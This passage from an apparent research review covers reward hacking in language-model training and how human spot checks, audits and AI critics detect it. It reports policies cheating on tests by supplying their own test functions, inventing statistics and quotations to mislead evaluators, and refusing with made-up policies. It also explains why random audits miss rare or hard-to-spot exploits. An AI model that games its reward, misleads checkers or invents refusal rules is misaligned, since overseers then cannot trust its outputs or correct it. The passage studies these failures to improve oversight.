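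Continually updating the judge also makes progress harder to measure. If a policy's average score rises from 6 to 7 while the judge is changing, the answers may have improved, or the judge may be giving higher scores to answers of the same quality. The judge and the policy can also develop the same errors, such as favoring ornate prose.

Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, address this by keeping the reward fixed while an agent revises its work and changing it only between rounds. They attack the reward with test cases before using it, and accept a repair only if the reward still correctly judges every earlier case it got right. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, let the rubrics change but keep the test of success fixed. They use the rubrics to generate improvements to the software around a fixed language model, and keep an improvement only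 if it raises scores on a separate set of tasks. Both approaches need labels or scores that don't drift. Feng and colleagues take theirs from language models, and note that their rule also preserves wrong labels.

### How much a failed attack proves

After adversarial training, developers usually report that the attack no longer works. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%, because an attack that worked 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of failing every time. But an attack with a success rate just under 1% would still succeed thousands of times in a million answers.

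The estimate also applies only to attacks of the same kind. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker stopped succeeding after two rounds, but it searched for answers on which two particular reward models disagreed. When Beigi and colleagues trained policies with the same method, sycophancy still rose well above its starting level. Training the reward model against letter edits, guided swaps and inserted sentences together likewise left it vulnerable to plausible word swaps.

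A more convincing test would use an attacker that played no part in the retraining and had at least as large a search budget as the policy will have. Even then, someone has to recognize the successful attacks. If the attacker finds a new way to write bad essays that every available judge scores highly, the failure won't show in the scores.

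## Human spot checks and how people are misled

If an exploit fools every available judge, somebody outside the training loop has to look at the answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a version of this for graders that only accept or reject. The record of a training run holds the prompts, the answers and the grader's verdicts. It would look the same whether all the accepted answers were good or some were bad, so a monitor that has only this record can't tell which is the case. An agent that searches training logs for exploits gets around this limit by applying its own standard of good work, but that standard may miss the same flaws the grader misses.

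People are the usual source of outside evidence, but they can read only a tiny fraction of a million answers. Developers can put a small human sample to three uses:

- They can stop training when human ratings stop improving.
- They can use the ratings as new labels and retrain the value model on the current policy's answers.
- They can penalize the exploits that checkers catch, so that exploitation stops paying.

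### How many checks it takes to find an exploit

Suppose a share $q$ of the policy's answers exploit the value model, and checkers recognize a share $s$ of the exploits they read. The probability that $n$ random checks find at least one is

$$1 - (1 - qs)^n.$$

The table gives this probability for 300 checks, which take 50 hours at ten minutes each.

| Share of answers that exploit | Checkers recognize all | Checkers recognize half | Checkers recognize one in ten |
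|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 3% |

The preceding figures are illustrative and assume that checkers never raise a false alarm. Suppose instead that 1% of answers are exploits, and that checkers recognize half of them but also wrongly flag 5% of sound answers. Among 300 answers, they will flag one or two exploits and about 15 sound answers. Someone then has to work out which flags are right, and a developer who penalizes every flagged answer will mostly penalize sound ones.

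### Stopping before quality falls

A stopping rule needs an estimate of average quality, so the sample has to be random. Even then, the estimate is noisy. If human ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 15, the average of 100 ratings has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2.1. A drop of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance. Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many ratings.

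Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried this kind of rule on two open-ended tasks. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert. In one set of runs, training paused every 50 steps while the expert graded 100 answers, and it continued unless the average grade had dropped by a standard deviation or more. Quality usually peaked within a few hundred steps, but the peak came at a different point in each run, so a developer can't reuse the stopping point from an earlier run. They also found the decline hard to reverse.

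Stopping training preserves what the policy has learned from the value model, which may not be much. To set an upper bound, Ye and Benton trained policies directly on the expert's grades, which raised those grades by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Policies trained against an unimproved judge and stopped at the first decline gained about 3 points for stories and 7 for plans, or 8% and 39% of the upper bound.

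A stopping rule also works only if people follow it. OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off about the flattering ChatGPT update, but the company launched it anyway.

### Fresh labels on the current policy's answers

As training goes on, the policy's answers become less like the ones people labeled. Ackermann and Ishida (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduce this mismatch without new labels by giving more weight to the labeled answers that the current policy would be likely to write. This improved the final policies for summarization and chat. But reweighting can't add human judgments about a trick the earlier policy never used.

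New labels can help. Ye and Benton repeatedly trained the policy, had the expert write detailed feedback on its latest answers, and updated the judge. The table shows the results for stories, with approximate numbers of grades.

| How the policy was trained | Share of the possible gain | Expert grades used |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the expert's grades | 100% | 150,000 |
| Against a judge with an updated grading prompt | Up to 35% | 3,000 |
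| Against a judge fine-tuned on a little feedback | About 80% | 7,500 |
| Against a judge fine-tuned on much more feedback | 100% | 50,000 |

For the experiment plans, fine-tuning achieved the full gain with a tenth of the grades that direct training needed. A reward model that learned only from the expert's numbers, without the written explanations, led to overoptimization within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as the last row of the table.

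Even the less demanding fine-tuning would take people a long time, since grading 7,500 stories at ten minutes each comes to 1,250 hours. The study also used a language model as the expert, so it measures how much grading a judge needs to learn to copy a fixed standard. It provides little evidence about how well people would supply a standard when they are tired or disagree.

Google DeepMind reports a larger saving in labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 preference labels. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the system requested a label for the pair whose outcome was most uncertain according to an ensemble of 100 small scoring networks. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy did as well as one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000 labels collected in advance.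 The team extrapolates to a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but did not run that experiment.

This study also simulated the human with a larger reward model trained on real preferences. The same simulator scored the final policies, so exploiting its quirks counted as improvement. Still, both studies support a prediction that Gao and colleagues derived from their 2022 formula but never tested, namely that retraining the value model in stages lets a policy improve further before quality falls.

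### When exploitation stops paying

Tax authorities audit few returns and rely on penalties to deter the rest. The same arithmetic applies to training. Let $a$ be the share of answers that people audit, $s$ the share of audited exploits they recognize, $g$ the reward that an undetected exploit gains over honest work, and $L$ the penalty for a detected one, also measured from the reward for honest work. An exploit gains $g$ with probability $1 - as$ and loses $L$ with probability $as$, so it stops paying when

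$$a\,s\,L > (1 - a\,s)\,g.$$

If the penalty equals the gain, checkers have to catch more than half of all exploits. If they audit 10% of answers and recognize half the exploits they see, they catch 5% of exploits ($as = 0.05$), and the penalty has to exceed 19 times the gain. If they audit only 1% of answers and still recognize half the exploits they see, it has to exceed 199 times the gain.

A very large penalty has a limited effect under GRPO, which divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, because one extreme reward inflates that deviation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, prove that in a group of 16 answers, the penalized answer's advantage can't fall below −3.75 however large the penalty. Each of the other 15 answers, including any exploits the audit missed, gets an advantage of nearly 0.25.

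The recognition rate won't stay constant either, because penalties based on human checks also select for exploits that people don't notice. Suppose a policy uses two exploits equally often, and checkers recognize the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. They audit half of all answers, and a caught exploit loses three times what an uncaught one gains, so an exploit is no longer worth using if checkers catch more than a quarter of its uses. They catch 45% of the first and 5% of the second. The policy abandons the first and keeps the second, and average recognition drops from 50% to 10%.

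Li and colleagues tested deterrence on programming problems, using a complete set of tests as the auditor instead of people. Policies could cheat by supplying their own test function, which the regular grader then ran. A policy gained 3 points over an ordinary failure by cheating and lost 3 points if caught, and the team could audit a third of the accepted answers. The complete tests recognize every cheat, so the left side of the inequality is 0.33 × 3, or about 1, and the right side is 0.67 × 3, or about 2. By this calculation, random audits should fail to deter cheating. Late in training, 46% to 56% of answers were indeed still cheats when the team audited single answers at random.

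### Random checks and targeted checks

Li and colleagues nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps on the same budget by changing which answers they audited. They started with the groups in which the cheap grader had accepted the fewest answers, and audited every accepted answer in each. Under GRPO, a cheating answer gains most when few others in its group are accepted. Its advantage is 3.75 if it is the only accepted answer out of 16, but 0.25 if 15 are accepted. This method used about half as many audits as random selection because the budget shrank as cheating became rarer.

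The size of the penalty also mattered. When a caught cheat received the same reward as an ordinary failure, auditing these groups worked no better than auditing groups chosen at random. In a second environment, the team instead scaled up the penalty to compensate for unaudited answers. This also reduced cheating, but the final policies were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than policies trained with targeted audits.

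In open-ended work, a developer can't count passing answers but can check the ones with the highest scores. If 1% of answers are exploits and all of them rank in the top 5% by score, one in five top-ranked answers is an exploit. A developer would then need to check 14 top-ranked answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit, compared with about 300 answers chosen at random. This advantage disappears late in a run if nearly every answer earns the top grade, as happened in the Meta and Yale experiment. Checking only top-ranked answers also doesn't show how good the average answer is, so a developer who wants a stopping rule still needs some random checks.

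The evidence is mixed on whether disagreement is a good basis for choosing examples. Ye and Benton found that choosing answers the judge graded inconsistently, or answers on which the judge and the expert differed most, produced no better a judge than choosing at random. But they were choosing only 5 to 10 examples to put in a prompt or turn into a rubric, from a pool of about 100, which leaves little room for selection to help. Asghari and colleagues chose from a much larger pool, all the possible pairs of 16 answers for thousands of prompts. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, their method would skip the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and request a label for "positive" and "Neutral". This saves labels by avoiding uninformative comparisons, but it gives no priority to an exploit that all the scoring networks overrate.

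### When people approve more wrong answers

All of this assumes that a checker who reads an exploit has a fair chance of recognizing it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training reduces that chance. It used two tasks with known answers to measure how often people were wrong.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team used PPO to train one version against a reward model fitted to human judgments of such arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to general chat preferences. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to difficult problems. Human evaluators in a pilot study mostly ran two or three simple tests, so the team set the reward to 1 if a solution passed the problem's two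 simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

The team then paid people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which, and paid more for correct judgments. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
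|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. In the first row, people recognized 35% of wrong answers, down from 59%. If 1% of a policy's answers were exploits, that drop would lower the chance of finding at least one in 300 checks from 83% to 65%.

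The trained reading model produced more convincing made-up statistics and quotations, and more consistent arguments for wrong options. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests. One wrong program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote, but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and ran more varied tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors.

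As a control, the team trained policies with a reward for true correctness. These policies gave more correct answers, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. In the reading task, their explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, made the answers misleading.

The reward in the reading task was more flawed than the paper disclosed. Other researchers later inspected the code and found that neither reward model received the passage, and that the policy received only its opening, up to 482 tokens of a text that averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, the opening was not enough to determine the answer in 86% to 89% of cases. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognize it, training could teach the policy little except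 how to sound right.

The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages, a newer Llama model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate judges with no time to check a long text.

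The reading result is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, where developers normally supply the text. It is better evidence about training on work that the value model cannot check, which is common in open-ended tasks. Scientific Judge, for instance, read abstracts but could not tell whether anyone had run the experiments. The programming result is less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics doubted that this explained most of the effect. However, only ten people judged the programs. Nine of them made more errors after the model was trained, and the average increase was barely significant (p = 0.049).

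*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) shows the same incentive more directly. It describes policies trained solely to change the beliefs of a listener, played by another model. In tests on cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, false claims against a stubborn listener rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Models can also mislead real people without special training. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), paid human persuaders who argued for wrong answers lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 7.8 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered it further. Claude also helped quiz takers more than the human persuaders did when arguing for right answers.

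### Helping the checker

A second model can point out what a checker might miss. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI on code from real-world assistant tasks in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a GPT-4 family model that reads a question and an answer and comments on specific passages. Its closest predecessor, from 2022, was a smaller model evaluated on an easier test.

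Training such a critic runs into the same problem, because people who overlook a bug can't tell that a critique missed it. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what the critiques should have found. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic with PPO.

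Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors and more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. Those reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. At that pace, 300 checks would take 250 hours.

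CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments found more bugs than people working alone and reported fewer false ones than the model working alone, but they were no more thorough than the model.

In a further test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without a critique, second raters did so only 6% of the time. Part of this gap could come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized. Some critiques may also have persuaded raters of faults that weren't there. McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy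 on labels from assisted raters. They warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own, and a policy learns to exploit such biases.

How AI help is presented to people matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing people the AI's search results and quoted evidence raised it to 91.3%.

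Showing people the AI's verdict and reasoning made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence helped when the AI was right and didn't significantly reduce accuracy when it was wrong. In a later round, the evidence no longer helped practiced checkers, and showing them reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores together made them less accurate.

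People added much less in a broader test. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered general knowledge, long texts and the detection of deception. People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones. Combining the two raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. On items where the model had little confidence, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they accepted correct suggestions. They did not become significantly better at catching the model's mistakes, which is what a spot check requires.

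AI assistance may work better when the standard is explicit. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases against a list of legal requirements. When an AI assistant helped, they caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its bad advice. Fact-checking and legal review have answers that a checker can look up, but none of these studies tested whether assistance helps people judge a story.

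### Which exploits a spot check finds

Spot checks are good at finding exploits that are frequent and easy to see. The Meta and Yale team inspected more than 100 answers, and all were refusals backed by an invented policy, so reading two or three would have been enough to find the exploit. Empty templates, needless goodbyes and medical answers that have tripled in length are also easy to notice. Some visible habits escape a checker who reads answers one at a time. A single mention of a goblin looks like a joke, and only a reader who sees many answers together will notice that the mentions are repeated.

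Random spot checks miss most rare exploits, and targeted checks help only if the exploit shows up in the scores or in disagreement between models.

Checkers can miss persuasive exploits even when they are common, because they read them and approve. Spending more time on each answer can help. Suppose 5% of a policy's research summaries cite invented evidence, and a checker notices it 10% of the time in ten minutes but 80% of the time in an hour, by looking up the sources. In fifty hours, the checker could do 300 quick checks, with a 78% chance of finding at least one case, or 50 slow checks, with an 87% chance. The slow checks also produce more reliable labels for retraining, but they depend on having something to look up. Experts barely agree on how promising a research proposal is, so an extra hour spent judging one may make the checker more confident but no more accurate.
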